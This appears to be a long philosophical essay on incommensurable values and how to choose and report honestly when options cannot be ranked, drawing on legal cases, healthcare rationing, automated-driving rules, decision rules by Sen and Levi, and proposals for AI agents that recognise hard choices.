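If refusing to compare values has consequences, perhaps people should decide whether to compare them by looking at those consequences, as the American legal scholar Frederick Schauer proposed. In *Instrumental Commensurability* (1998), he argues that commensurability is often "best thought of as being chosen rather than as simply existing". He imagined a friend telling him that she had the same car as his white Subaru. It would be silly of him to reply that the serial numbers were different, because that difference doesn't matter for the purposes of the conversation. On his view, people often treat values as comparable, or as not comparable, for similarly practical reasons.

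Waldron (1994), in *Fake Incommensurability*, a reply to an article by Schauer, gives a legal example. A country might be fairly sure that free speech and economic efficiency are values of the same kind, yet still decide that judges must never balance them and must always give speech priority. One possible reason is that judges who were free to balance the two would protect speech too little. Waldron agrees that such a policy can make sense, because the best procedure for an institution may not be the one a god would use.

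Strictly speaking, a rule that speech always comes first ranks the two values, so it is a case of trumping, not incommensurability. A court that announces, "We will not weigh speech against efficiency," is describing its own policy, and the statement can be true. But if the judges announce that the two can't be weighed while privately thinking they can, they are saying something they believe to be false. In Waldron's account of the proposal, the consequences that matter are those of people generally believing the view. Openly announcing that the view is only a policy might therefore lose some of the benefit, and a society would then have to choose between that benefit and candour.

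Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt, in *Tragic Choices* (1978), suggest why societies so often give up candour. They distinguish deciding how much of a scarce good to provide from deciding who gets it. One of their examples is kidney dialysis, which was once so scarce in the United States that some hospitals had to select patients. People want to believe that their society treats life as beyond price, but they also don't want it to spend everything it has on saving lives. Openly deciding who gets dialysis makes it obvious that they can't have both.

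Calabresi and Bobbitt argue that societies prefer methods that hide the conflict. A market spreads the decision among many buyers, so nobody seems to have made it. A jury or a local committee can decide without giving reasons. Eventually people notice what the method is hiding, and the society switches to another. A default hides the conflict even better, since officials can say they never decided anything.

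One argument for concealment is that if a government published the price at which it would stop trying to save a life, people might come to care less about saving lives, and those it turned away might feel insulted as well as unlucky. But patients can't challenge reasons they haven't been given. If a committee quietly favours married people or churchgoers, a rejected patient may never find out. Concealment also makes errors like the one over newborn screening harder to correct, because people have to compare two programmes to notice that one does far more good for the money.

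### Judges who have to decide

Some institutions are not allowed to refuse to decide. Under article 4 of the French Civil Code, which dates from 1804, a judge who declines to give judgment because the law is silent, obscure or insufficient may be prosecuted for a denial of justice. The rule has a practical justification. If a builder sues a customer for €10,000 and the judge finds the case too difficult to decide, the customer keeps the money. The judge has in effect found for the customer, but without giving reasons or a judgment that the builder could appeal.

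A judge who must decide a dispute can do so without pretending that one side has the better case. A legal system can have a rule for disputes that the evidence doesn't settle, such as the rule that a claimant who fails to prove her case loses. A judge who applies it can truthfully say that the evidence was evenly balanced. Ethics has no obvious equivalent, which is one reason to be careful about using arguments from one subject in the other. *No best answer?*, an article on incommensurability in law, criticises writers who apply ethical arguments about individual choices unchanged to legal problems.

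In Re A (2000), the English Court of Appeal faced a choice a little like Sophie's. Conjoined twins, whom the court called Jodie and Mary, had been born that August. Mary's heart and lungs could not keep her alive, so she depended on blood pumped by Jodie's heart. Doctors expected both girls to die within months if they stayed joined. Separating them would probably give Jodie a fairly normal life, but it would kill Mary at once. The parents, devout Catholics, refused consent because they could not accept killing one daughter to save the other. The hospital asked the courts whether it could lawfully operate.

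Without the operation, both children would die. The judges could have left the decision with the parents, but by then that would also have been a ruling, and everyone knew it would lead to both deaths. All three judges allowed the operation, but they gave different reasons why it would not be murder. Lord Justice Ward compared it to defending Jodie against a threat to her life, even though Mary was entirely innocent. Lord Justice Brooke relied mainly on the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse an act that prevents a greater evil. When surgeons separated the twins in November 2000, Mary died and Jodie survived.

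Re A is not a clear example of incommensurability. Ward thought the balance heavily favoured Jodie, because Mary was going to die soon whatever anyone did. People who thought the operation wrong mostly objected to the killing, and would have objected however the outcomes compared. The case better supports another part of the argument. Because the judges had to decide, they also had to publish their reasons, which lawyers and philosophers have been able to criticise ever since. If the hospital had quietly done nothing, there would have been much less to criticise.

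### What a car does when nobody has set a standard

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's federal transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. The commission held that true dilemmas, such as a choice between one human life and another, depend too much on the situation for anyone to standardise them or program a response that is ethically beyond question. It also ruled that software must not select victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition, though programming that reduces the number of injuries in general may be justifiable.

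There is a good case for this caution. A human driver who swerves in an emergency makes one decision in a fraction of a second, and a court can consider the circumstances afterwards. A programmer would be deciding in advance, for thousands of cars, which sort of person to sacrifice.

But the car will still do something. According to Wang, the software usually compares possible paths at every moment and picks the one that scores best on a formula combining safety, comfort, progress and energy use. Engineers set the weights in this formula by testing the car in different scenarios, and nobody claims that they are a defensible ethical judgment about who should bear which risks. Cars with the same software will respond in the same way to the same situation, so the weights work as a standard even though no one adopted them as one. They also matter in ordinary driving, not just in dramatic dilemmas.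 A car that leaves a little more room for an oncoming lorry, and so a little less for a cyclist, shifts some risk onto the cyclist.

German law has since adopted part of the commission's approach. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act requires the accident-avoidance systems of driverless vehicles to put human life above other interests. If the system can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh those people by personal characteristics. The European Union's 2022 technical rules for fully automated vehicles contain a similar ban. These laws exclude some bad reasons for hitting one person rather than another, but they don't specify whom the car should hit if it can avoid only one of two people. The outcome still depends on the software's other settings and the layout of the road.

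### When waiting is worth its cost

Still, some delays are justified, and a simple model helps to separate them from the rest. Suppose that one of two options is right, that choosing the wrong one causes a loss of 100, and that an adviser who decides today has a 0.5 chance of being right. If she waits, she can learn enough to raise that chance to 0.6, but the delay causes a loss of c.

expected cost of deciding now: 0.5 × 100 = 50

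expected cost of waiting: 0.4 × 100 + c = 40 + c

Waiting is better only if c is below 10. She should therefore wait if c is 4 but decide now if c is 15, even though she would be more likely to be right later.

The calculation assumes that there is a right answer. If the options are incommensurable, neither is the wrong one, and further study can't make her more likely to pick the better one. She would lose c and gain nothing. Declaring two options incommensurable is therefore hard to reconcile with asking for more time to work out which is better.

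Usually the adviser won't be sure whether a ranking exists. Let q be the probability she assigns to there being one. The expected gain from waiting is 10q, so at a 30% chance of a hidden ranking, she should wait only if the loss from delay is less than 3. The more confident she is that the options are incommensurable, the smaller the loss she should accept for further study.

The model also treats the cost of waiting as a single number, c, separate from the options, which is often unrealistic. If Sartre's student delays for a month, he spends that month with his mother and away from the war. If he can't weigh those against each other in the original choice, he can't easily combine them into c. He can still recognise that by waiting he is taking one of the options, staying with his mother, a month at a time.

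Defenders of delay can argue that time can produce a new option, which is a better reply than the hope of finding the right answer. Suppose there is a 1 in 20 chance that waiting will reveal a third option that is better than both existing ones by at least 100 on every permissible weighting. Waiting is then worth a loss of up to 5, even if the original options are certainly incommensurable. Nussbaum's tragic question is partly meant to start the search for such an option. Liver transplants may offer a real example. Besides comparing rules about distance, Bertsimas and colleagues tested a new way to predict which patients were likely to die or become too ill for a transplant within three months. In simulations that kept the existing distribution policy, using this method instead of the standard urgency score led to an average of 418 fewer deaths a year. Better predictions don't settle how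 much distance should matter, but they can save lives while people debate it.

Delay can also leave the decision to someone with more authority to make it. A patient might arrive at hospital unconscious and need one of two treatments, one offering a longer life and the other more likely to preserve his ability to speak. His doctor may think that these are incommensurable and that another week of reading won't help her rank them. If he is likely to wake up tomorrow, she should keep him stable and let him choose, because it is his life and he has the best claim to decide. If he won't survive the night without treatment, she has to choose for him.

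## The view that one can admit there is no ranking and still choose

The doctor who has to choose a treatment for her unconscious patient could tell his family, "Neither treatment is better and they aren't equal. I'm going to give him the first one." These statements don't conflict, because one is about the treatments and the other is about what she will do.

Defenders of a third position agree that it would be false to call one of two incommensurable options better, and that refusing to act has bad consequences, but they think a person can act without making the false claim. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gave the position its best-known formal statement. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, points to "decisional inescapability", meaning that people may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. He and others who hold this view need to explain how a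 choice can be rational when no option is best, and how people can settle on an option when their reasons don't determine which to choose.

### Optimal and maximal options

An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, and maximal if no alternative is better. The same options meet both definitions when people can rank every pair, but if they cannot rank some pair, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

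Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, imagines Ashraf, an opponent of terrorism in West Asia. A terrorist group threatens to destroy the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and to kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf can prevent only one of these attacks. Sen thinks that Ashraf could reason as carefully as possible and still find neither rescue at least as good as the other. Suppose he could also do nothing, which is worse than either rescue. Both rescues are then maximal and neither is optimal, so Ashraf may choose either of them but may not do nothing. Many people will think that a thousand lives obviously matter more than a city. If they are right, Ashraf's case is a bad example, but Sen's distinction still applies wherever two options really can't be ranked.

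Sen points out that an incomplete ranking need not leave any question about the options unanswered. In his example, "saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the people" is false, and so is the reverse. Sen asks anyone who insists that one of these must be true to argue for it, and he thinks it begs the question to say that a full ranking would help people decide. Dorr and colleagues give a linguistic argument for Comparability, which is at least the kind of argument he asks for. Sen dismisses "non-commensurability" as an over-hyped issue, but he means only the lack of a common unit, which doesn't prevent someone who loves bananas and hates apples from choosing the banana.

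His other example is Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two haystacks. In the usual version the stacks are equally good, but Sen prefers one in which one stack is probably larger or tastier and the ass can't tell which. He jokes that the ass "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'". It should have eaten from one of the stacks, because either would have been far better than starving.

In Sen's version, the ass doesn't know how the haystacks rank, though a ranking exists. Sen calls this tentative incompleteness, where the chooser hasn't ranked the options yet but might be able to with more information or thought. In assertive incompleteness, she has finished reasoning and concluded that there is no ranking. She may choose a maximal option in either case, but she should declare the options incommensurable only if she believes the incompleteness is assertive.

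Sen's rule doesn't excuse people from trying to rank their options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who has borrowed a weapon from a friend. The friend now wants it back but is a danger to others. Protecting people from serious harm plainly matters more than returning the weapon on time, so an adviser who said the two couldn't be ranked would be wrong. Partial rankings can also settle large questions. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery, although Sen imagines that they would have disagreed about how large a role markets should have afterwards.

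### Levi on choosing while values conflict

The American philosopher Isaac Levi reached a similar position by a different route. In *Hard Choices*, Levi (1986) argues that people often have to act without having balanced their values against each other, and that a rational act need only be "admissible", not optimal. In his chapter *Value Structures*, Jones owes Smith money and can repay her in cash, by cheque or not at all. If he accepts that he should pay his debts, he must rank both ways of paying above not paying. His obligation doesn't require him to rank cash above cheque or to rank them equally. Levi thinks most values rule out some rankings of a person's options but leave more than one.

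An option is admissible, in Levi's sense, if it is best on at least one permissible way of evaluating the options. This is a stricter test than Sen's. In the example of the school places, suppose the town also considers a compromise, M, between parental choice (A) and the lottery (B). M fills half the places by each method and scores 5.3 for both liberty and equality.

| Weight on liberty | A | B | M |
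|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |

Neither A nor B beats the compromise, M, at every weight, so M is maximal and Sen's rule permits it. But M is never the best option, because at every weight either A or B scores at least 5.5, so Levi's rule forbids it.

Levi (2006), in *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best*, defends this result with an example about the Iraq War. George wants to stay and Tony wants to leave at once, and both rank a phased withdrawal second. If each thinks the phased withdrawal is closer in value to his worst option than to his best, no weighted average of their views ranks it first. Levi concludes that they may stay or leave, but may not compromise. He objects to maximality because it would allow the phased withdrawal.

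The compromise does have an advantage, because M is never more than 0.7 behind the winner, while A and B can each be 0.8 behind. This would be a reason to choose M as insurance if one weight were correct and nobody knew which. But if all the weights are merely permissible, the town has no hidden mistake to insure against, and Levi's rule looks more reasonable. M might still reduce resentment between the two groups of parents, but then the town should include that benefit in the scores.

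Levi's rule also has an awkward consequence, which he accepts. If A and M were the only policies, M would be admissible, because it wins at a weight of 0.4. Adding B makes M inadmissible, even though B isn't better than M. Some decision theorists regard this as inconsistent. The right rule is still disputed. Bradley (2015) proposes another rule, Strong Maximality, in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, while Horton and Ross defend a view close to Levi's in *Evaluative Uncertainty and Permissible Preference*.

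In *Moral Struggle*, the opening chapter of *Hard Choices*, Levi compares knowledge of good and evil to scientific knowledge, which is incomplete and open to improvement. His chooser suspends judgement between several rankings and may later settle on one. Because she hasn't declared that there is no ranking, she has less to defend than someone who has.

### Picking, lotteries, procedures and commitments

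Both rules can leave more than one option to choose from. Sen says that reasoning alone can't guide the choice between maximal options, and he isn't troubled by this. Other philosophers have described several ways to make that choice.

The simplest way to decide without a ranking is to pick. In "Picking and Choosing" (1977), Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing, which is selecting for a reason, from picking, which is selecting without a preference. A shopper who wants tomato soup picks when she takes one of several identical tins. Picking is honest, since she doesn't claim that her tin is better. But she is indifferent between the tins and loses nothing by leaving the others, whereas Sartre's student would lose something important either way. If he picked between staying with his mother and going to war as the shopper picks a tin, he might not be irrational,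 but people would wonder whether he had understood what he was giving up.

A lottery also settles the choice without a reason for the result, but there can be a good reason to use one. John Broome argued in 1990 that when several people have equal claims to something they can't all have, a lottery is fair because it gives each of them an equal chance. This argument fits cases where people compete for a place or a medicine. It fits the student's case less well, because his mother and his country are not competing in this way.

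A lottery isn't neutral between values either. In Boot's example, where a hospital can treat only 500 of 1,000 patients, treating the sicker half produces 500 years of healthy life and treating the other half produces 1,000. An equal lottery would treat about 250 patients from each group and produce about 750 years, but it would leave about 250 of the sicker patients untreated. Giving everyone the same chance is therefore a decision about how much need and benefit should count, and the hospital should defend it as it would any other.

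A fair procedure is more demanding than a lottery, because people have to give each other reasons. Herlitz (2024), in *Incommensurability and healthcare priority setting*, notes that some writers on healthcare want fixed criteria, such as cost-effectiveness or concern for the severely ill, while others emphasise public deliberation. He combines the two. The criteria exclude some options and leave others incommensurable, and the decision process then serves as a tiebreaker among those that remain. He calls the deciders' room to choose the "scope of choice freedom", and it grows as incommensurability increases. A committee using this approach could vote on whether to treat the sicker patients first, but it couldn't vote to treat only men.

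Herlitz argues that treating the remaining options as incommensurable works better than treating them as equally good, and the small improvement test suggests one reason. If the two ways of using the hospital's budget were exactly equal, a new trial that found one extra day of benefit for one group would settle the matter. If they are incommensurable, the committee would still need to deliberate after such a finding. Herlitz also counts options as incommensurable when it is vague which is better or when they are on a par, so a hospital can use his approach without first resolving the philosophical dispute.

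He also considers a harder objection, that the hospital could add another criterion instead of holding a vote. It could, for example, favour patients with young children, but somebody would then have to justify this to everyone it put at a disadvantage. A good procedure at least gives the patients who lose a chance to argue their case beforehand. Whether this is enough depends heavily on who sits on the committee. If nobody on it has ever had the milder form of the disease, the vote may just reflect that.

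The last method is commitment. In 2013 Chang distinguished given reasons, which people find in their circumstances, from will-based reasons, which they create by an act of will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her as saying that "we create will-based reasons and receive given ones". When two options are on a par, the given reasons don't settle which to take. On Chang's view, the student could commit himself to caring for his mother, which would give him a further reason to stay. He would still have that reason if he faced the same choice again.

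Many people will doubt that anyone can create a reason just by willing it, since it seems a cruel man could then make cruelty reasonable by committing himself to it. Chang can answer this case, because will-based reasons apply only after the given reasons have run out, and there are plenty of given reasons against cruelty. A promise also creates a reason, but it gives someone else a claim, and the person who made it usually can't cancel it alone. The student can cancel a private commitment whenever he likes, so it is less clear what holds him to it. Nien-hê Hsieh suggests, more modestly, that a successful career may require a person to value what that career offers. A law student who comes to love law may later have less reason to switch to music, even if her original decision created no reason by itself.

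Commitment suits a person deciding about her own life, and it answers the complaint that picking is too casual. It is much less useful to an institution. A hospital that commits itself to the sickest patients may have a new reason to keep treating them, but the patients it turns away can ask why that commitment should bind them.

### Two good people who choose differently

If reasons can permit either of two options, people with the same reasons may choose differently. Rosalind Hursthouse accepts this in *On Virtue Ethics* (1999). She calls a dilemma irresolvable when there are no moral grounds for favouring one action over the other, and argues that two virtuous people in the same dilemma may then do different things and both act well. For example, of two pupils in the position Sartre described, one might stay and look after his mother patiently, while the other might go and do what he can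 to make sure his mother isn't left alone. On Hursthouse's view, they can disagree without either being at fault.

This conflicts with the idea that if an act is right for one person, anyone in the same circumstances ought to do it. Hursthouse can keep the weaker claim that if staying is permissible for one pupil, it is permissible for the other. She also thinks that some dilemmas are tragic, and that even a virtuous person who gets through one without acting badly may find that it has marred her life.

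Hursthouse focuses on how a person chooses and carries out an option, rather than on which option he chooses. An adviser can help with this even when she can't rank the options. She can check that the student understands what would be lost with each one and that he isn't choosing out of spite towards his father.

### A specimen answer to Sartre's student

An adviser who wanted to be honest about the gap and still useful to the student might answer like this:

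> I've thought about this as carefully as I can, and I don't believe that either course is better or that they're equal. If I heard tonight that the route through Spain was slightly safer than we feared, I still couldn't tell you to go. I may be wrong, but I doubt that we're missing a fact that would settle it. If you go, your mother will have lost the company of both her sons, and you may never reach England. If you stay, you'll leave to others a fight that you think is yours. I can't offer you a choice that lets nobody down. It would be worse than either to disappear without a word to her, to set out before talking to someone who knows how people are getting across, or to let the winter pass without deciding, because then you'll have stayed without ever having chosen to. You might find something better than the two plans you brought me if you ask whether her sister could move in and whether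 you could do anything against the occupation from here. If you don't, I think you should decide by Sunday week. It may help to imagine explaining your choice to her, and then to the men who went, and see which explanation you could stand by. I'd stay, but that's my own choice, and a decent person could make the other one. I hope you'll write to her whenever you can if you go, and won't hold it against her if you stay.

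The first paragraph is a declaration of incommensurability, and the adviser gives her evidence for it and admits that she may be wrong. The rest of the answer would still be useful if she were. She excludes three courses without having to weigh the mother against the war, and she looks for a new option before asking the student to choose between the old ones. (The sister is invented, since Sartre mentions no other relatives.)

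"I'd stay" is the riskiest sentence, because a worried young man may hear it as a claim that staying is better, which it isn't. An adviser with a lot of influence over him might do better to leave it out. That would not be dishonest, as long as she didn't deny having a leaning if he asked.

### Whether "not worse" is enough

Chang would object to Sen's half of this position. She defends comparativism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the view that facts about how the options compare are what make a choice objectively correct. These have to be positive facts, so it isn't enough that one option is not worse than the other. On her view, the student can justify choosing either course if the two are on a par, but can't justify choosing either if they are incomparable.

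This is partly right, because the fact that an option isn't worse can't be all that justifies choosing it. The number four is not less tasty than the colour blue, but that gives nobody a reason to choose the number. Raz supplies the missing justification by arguing that when two incommensurable options each have reasons in their favour, those reasons can justify choosing either one. The student can point to his mother's need, and add that none of his other options was better.

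Comparativism has more trouble with Ashraf's case. Suppose that saving Nineveh and saving the thousand people are incomparable, but each is better than doing nothing. A comparativist can tell Ashraf that doing nothing would be wrong, but she must also tell him that he couldn't justify either rescue. It seems more natural to say that he is justified in carrying out one of them because he has strong reasons for it and no better option.

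Chang denies that any bearers of value are incomparable. If she is right, comparativism never leaves a chooser without a justifiable option, and she and Sen would usually permit the same choices for different reasons. Their disagreement matters more for what a chooser can say in defense of a choice. On Sen's view, the student can justify staying without knowing whether his options are on a par or incomparable. Chang's view implies that he may have acted correctly but can't be sure until he has settled which they are, and philosophers still disagree about that.

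### When a choice becomes a precedent

Hursthouse's two pupils may choose differently without wronging anyone, but a public body that chose differently from one case to the next would be open to complaint. Suppose Boot's hospital treats the sicker patients in March and the less ill ones in April, because different managers are on duty and each picks what seems right. Even if both decisions are permissible, one of the sicker patients who missed out in April could object that the hospital treated her differently from people just like her, for no reason to do with her case.

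The hospital can avoid this by choosing once and making that choice a rule for everyone. But then patients with the milder disease lose every time, even though the hospital never established that their claim was weaker. Alternating by a published schedule would spread the loss, but treatment would then depend on the month in which someone falls ill. A lottery gives every patient the same rule and the same chance, which is probably why it appeals to people most when they can't agree on anything else. An individual who chooses afresh each time runs a different risk, because a series of permissible swaps can leave her with something worse than she started with.

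Another drawback of rules is that people forget where they came from. Suppose the town adopts the weight of 0.52 on liberty that its consultant openly chose for the school places. Two years later it has to choose between two plans for nursery places. Plan C scores 6 for liberty and 5 for equality, and plan D scores 5 for liberty and 6 for equality. An official who looks up the old weight finds that C wins by 5.52 to 5.48. With a weight of 0.48, D would have won by the same margin. If he reports that C is better "on the town's established weighting", councillors may think the weight came from research. His figures are accurate, but he has turned the town's honest choice about schools into a manufactured resolution about nurseries.

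The town can still have a good reason to follow its earlier decision. Parents may have planned around it, and treating schools and nurseries alike may be fairer than changing the weight for each new plan. The honest explanation is then that the town is using 0.52 because it used that weight before and people have relied on it, a reason that did not exist when it first chose. To give that explanation two years later, the council has to keep the range of permissible weights in the minutes next to the one it picked.

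## How to tell incommensurability from ignorance, and how to report it

A council that records a range of weights as permissible in its minutes is claiming that reason allows all of them. If one of those weights is correct but nobody knows which, the minutes should describe the range as a set of guesses. The figures would be the same in both cases, and the councillors would do most of the same things. They might hesitate, split their vote and reverse their decision a year later, whether or not there was a right answer.

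### What hesitation and disagreement can show

Someone may hesitate between two holidays because she is missing a fact about one of them, because she finds them equal, or because they are incommensurable. The hesitation can feel much the same in each case, so she may not know which is the cause.

Split votes are hardly more informative. Suppose nine councillors split 5 to 4 over two policies. If one policy is better and each councillor independently has a 60% chance of voting for it, a 5 to 4 split happens about 42% of the time. If neither is better and each councillor votes as if by coin toss, it happens about 49% of the time. An observer who thought these two explanations equally likely before the vote should then give the second a probability of about 54%. That small shift doesn't favour incommensurability over equality, because councillors could vote this way in either case.

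Thousands of voters can split 60 to 40 between two policies even though neither is better. Such a split would be easy to tell from coin-tossing, but people who vote on incommensurable policies don't usually toss coins. Each may lean towards a different permissible weight, and more of them may happen to lean towards liberty.

Choices are ambiguous too, even when only one person makes them. In the 2026 version of his paper, Wang imagines choosing between a holiday in Lisbon, which is cheaper, and one in Barcelona, which has Gaudí's buildings. A person who books Lisbon may prefer it. He may also find the cities incommensurable and pick one arbitrarily, or find them incommensurable at first and then bring himself to prefer Lisbon by thinking it over. If he books Barcelona the following year, he may have been guessing both times, been indifferent, or picked arbitrarily both times.

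The small improvement test can narrow down the explanations, and so can giving people more facts about the options and seeing whether they can then decide.

| | Missing facts | Unknown correct weight | Equality | Incommensurability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people hesitate, disagree and change their minds? | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Does a small improvement settle the choice? | Not always | Not always | Yes | No |
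| Do more facts about the options settle it? | Yes, if they are the missing ones | No | No | No |

If people still can't decide after both tests, the options probably aren't equal, and the indecision probably isn't due to lacking the facts they have now learned. But they may still not know the correct weight, if there is one, and the rival accounts of hard comparisons disagree about this.

### Why optimisers cannot find the gap

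Wang argues that AI agents are less able than people to recognise incommensurability, because engineers build them as optimisers, systems that select whichever option does best by some measure. He calls this the Identification Problem. He considers three places a designer might look for signs of incommensurability and argues that none is adequate.

The first is a weighted sum. Like any utility function, it gives each option a number, so the system will rank two options or rate them equal even if they are incommensurable.

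A Pareto set, like the frontier of liver-allocation rules, avoids reducing each option to a single number, but it keeps too many options. In Wang's example of a choice between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, both options are in the set because the first comes without cake, but nobody would find the choice hard. The set also can't distinguish incommensurability from equality. A shopper might be indifferent between a bag of three apples and four oranges and a bag of one apple and seven oranges, or might find them incommensurable. Both bags are in the set either way, because neither has more of both fruits.

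The remaining candidate is entropy, which measures how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over possible outputs. A system that gives two answers probabilities of 0.5 each has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for two answers, while one that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has an entropy of about 0.47. Wang argues that high entropy need not indicate a hard choice, since a system can also spread its probabilities evenly because it lacks information or because the options are equal. Low entropy does not rule out a hard choice either. If developers trained a system to recommend Lisbon every time, its entropy would be low even if the cities were incommensurable.

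Large language models complicate this argument, as Wang acknowledges, because they can label a choice as hard and explain why. He doesn't count this as identifying incommensurability. On his view, a model that discusses Lisbon and Barcelona is predicting text in the role of someone making a decision, and isn't making one itself. That may be right, but it matters less when the model is only giving advice. A traveller wants correct advice, so a model that reliably labelled hard choices as hard would be useful to him whether or not it found them hard itself.

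Wang's practical objection is therefore the more important one. To train such a model, developers would need correctly labelled examples, but records of choices rarely distinguish incommensurability from equality or uncertainty. A survey could offer "incommensurable" as an answer alongside "equally good", but most respondents would need some philosophical training to use the two answers consistently. Developers could hire a few experts instead, but Wang thinks a small group would be unrepresentative and lack democratic legitimacy.

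The same gap in the records affects systems that learn what people value from what they choose. If a thousand travellers pick arbitrarily between two cities and 540 of them pick Lisbon, a system trained on their bookings may learn a mild preference for Lisbon that none of them had. Wang calls this the unreliability problem. He also thinks people would be right to distrust an agent that never found a choice hard, just as they'd wonder about Sartre's student if he had decided easily. But he admits that it would be a double standard to hold this against AI alone, since ordinary computer programs have made decisions for people for decades without recognising incommensurability.

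### An ensemble of permissible weightings

Wang's proposed remedy draws on a model of incommensurability by the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They treat each permissible ranking as a juror. If some jurors prefer A and others prefer B, the options are incommensurable. Wang suggests building an agent the same way, from several scoring models that each use a slightly different permissible weighting. Engineers often combine models like this, usually by having them vote. Wang would instead require unanimity, so the agent would count one option as better only if every model scores it higher.

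Invented scores for the holiday example can show how this would work. Lisbon gets 8 for cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona gets 5 and 8. Cost has a weight of 0.45 in one model and 0.55 in the other, with the rest going to architecture.

| Option | Cost weighted at 0.45 | Cost weighted at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 6.65 | 6.35 |
| Lisbon | 6.35 | 6.65 |
| Lisbon, slightly cheaper (cost score 8.2) | 6.44 | 6.76 |
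| Lisbon, much cheaper (cost score 9) | 6.80 | 7.20 |

The models rank Lisbon and Barcelona differently, so the agent reports a hard choice. Making Lisbon slightly cheaper doesn't change that, as the small improvement test requires, but making it much cheaper leads both models to rank it first. If the two options were identical, each model would give them equal scores and the agent would be indifferent.

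The ensemble does better than the other three methods, but, as with the school policies, its weightings could all be permissible or could be guesses at a single correct one. If they are guesses, the agent may report a hard choice when one city is in fact better. Wang distinguishes the two cases by contrasting his ensemble with robust optimisation, an engineering method for decisions where the correct weights exist but are uncertain. With the ensemble, he says, the assumption is that there is no correct weighting. The designers make this assumption. The agent can tell its users that its weightings disagree, but whether the disagreement shows incommensurability or ignorance depends on what the designers knew when they chose the weightings.

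The ensemble also makes equality very rare. Two models with different weights can both score Lisbon and Barcelona equally only if the cities match on cost and on architecture. If a traveller were indifferent between a cheaper city and a prettier one, his agent would report a hard choice instead. Wang presents the idea as a conceptual exploration and has not tested it.

An agent that recognised a hard choice would still have to decide what to do, which Wang calls the Resolution Problem. People can sometimes deliberate until they come to prefer one option, as the student might by deciding what kind of son he wants to be. According to Wang, no known technology lets an agent revise its own objectives this way, and an agent that could might end up with objectives its users never wanted. The agent could instead hand the choice to a person, but a car about to hit something has no time for that,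 and picking at random may be the only alternative.

### Who decides what is permissible

The ensemble's answer depends heavily on the weights its designers include. If they had used 0.49 and 0.51 for cost, both models would have ranked the slightly cheaper Lisbon above Barcelona, and the agent would not have identified the choice as hard. With 0.1 and 0.9, the models would have ranked the two cities differently even with the much cheaper Lisbon.

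Any exact limit is hard to defend. Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, makes a similar point about belief. Some philosophers recommend holding a range of credences when the evidence is thin, because any single number would be arbitrary. Carr objects that the range faces the same worry, and suggests instead that people should be uncertain about what to believe. Designers could treat weights similarly. They might be almost sure that a weight of 0.5 on cost is permissible, fairly sure about 0.4 and doubtful about 0.2. The agent could then report how confident they were that the choice was hard, and wouldn't have to switch abruptly from "hard" to "easy" at an exact limit.

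Someone still has to make those judgements, and a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition software shows what can go wrong when the company that builds a system makes them alone. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes how the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched some of the members, and 40% of those it misidentified were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for such a risky task.

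With a low threshold, the police find more of the people they are looking for but also accuse more innocent people, so choosing a threshold means weighing those two effects. Amazon thought of the threshold as a setting for its customers to adjust, while the ACLU was thinking of the people in the photographs, who were not customers and had not agreed to any setting. Dobbe and colleagues propose that everyone a system affects should have a way to object while developers are designing and training it, and after they release it.

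Objections of this kind can reveal weights the designers overlooked or dismissed too quickly, but neither objections nor a vote can make a weight permissible. If most of a town voted to give no weight to cyclists' safety, the vote would settle what the town did, but cyclists could still say that no reasonable person would weigh their lives at nothing. Elected bodies have a good claim to choose among permissible weights. When they say which weights are permissible, they are making a moral claim that may be mistaken, and an honest report should give a credence for it.

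### What a calibrated report looks like

Suppose Sartre's student asks an adviser whether to stay or go. After thinking about it, she has a credence of 0.4 that staying is better, 0.3 that going is better, and 0.3 that the two are incommensurable. She leaves out exact equality because it seems unlikely. She could give him all three credences, tell him flatly that staying is better, or tell him flatly that the two are incommensurable.

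The Brier score, which meteorologists developed to judge forecasts, can be used to compare these reports. It treats each report as a list of three numbers, one for each claim. The true claim counts as 1 and the other two as 0. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the reported numbers and these values, so lower is better.

If she gives her credences and staying is in fact better, her loss is:

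(0.4 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.54

If going is better, it is:

(0.4 − 0)² + (0.3 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.74

The loss is also 0.74 if the options are incommensurable. A flat statement amounts to reporting 1 for one claim and 0 for the others. Its loss is 0 if it is true and 2 if it is false, with 1 for asserting a false claim and 1 for denying the true one.

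| What is true | Her credence | Loss if she gives all three credences | Loss if she says "staying is better" | Loss if she says "they are incommensurable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staying is better | 0.4 | 0.54 | 0 | 2 |
| Going is better | 0.3 | 0.74 | 2 | 2 |
| They are incommensurable | 0.3 | 0.74 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected loss | | 0.66 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

The expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by her credence in that outcome. For the candid report, this is 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.3 × 0.74 + 0.3 × 0.74 = 0.66. For "staying is better" it is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, because she thinks the statement has a 0.6 chance of being false. For the declaration it is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4.

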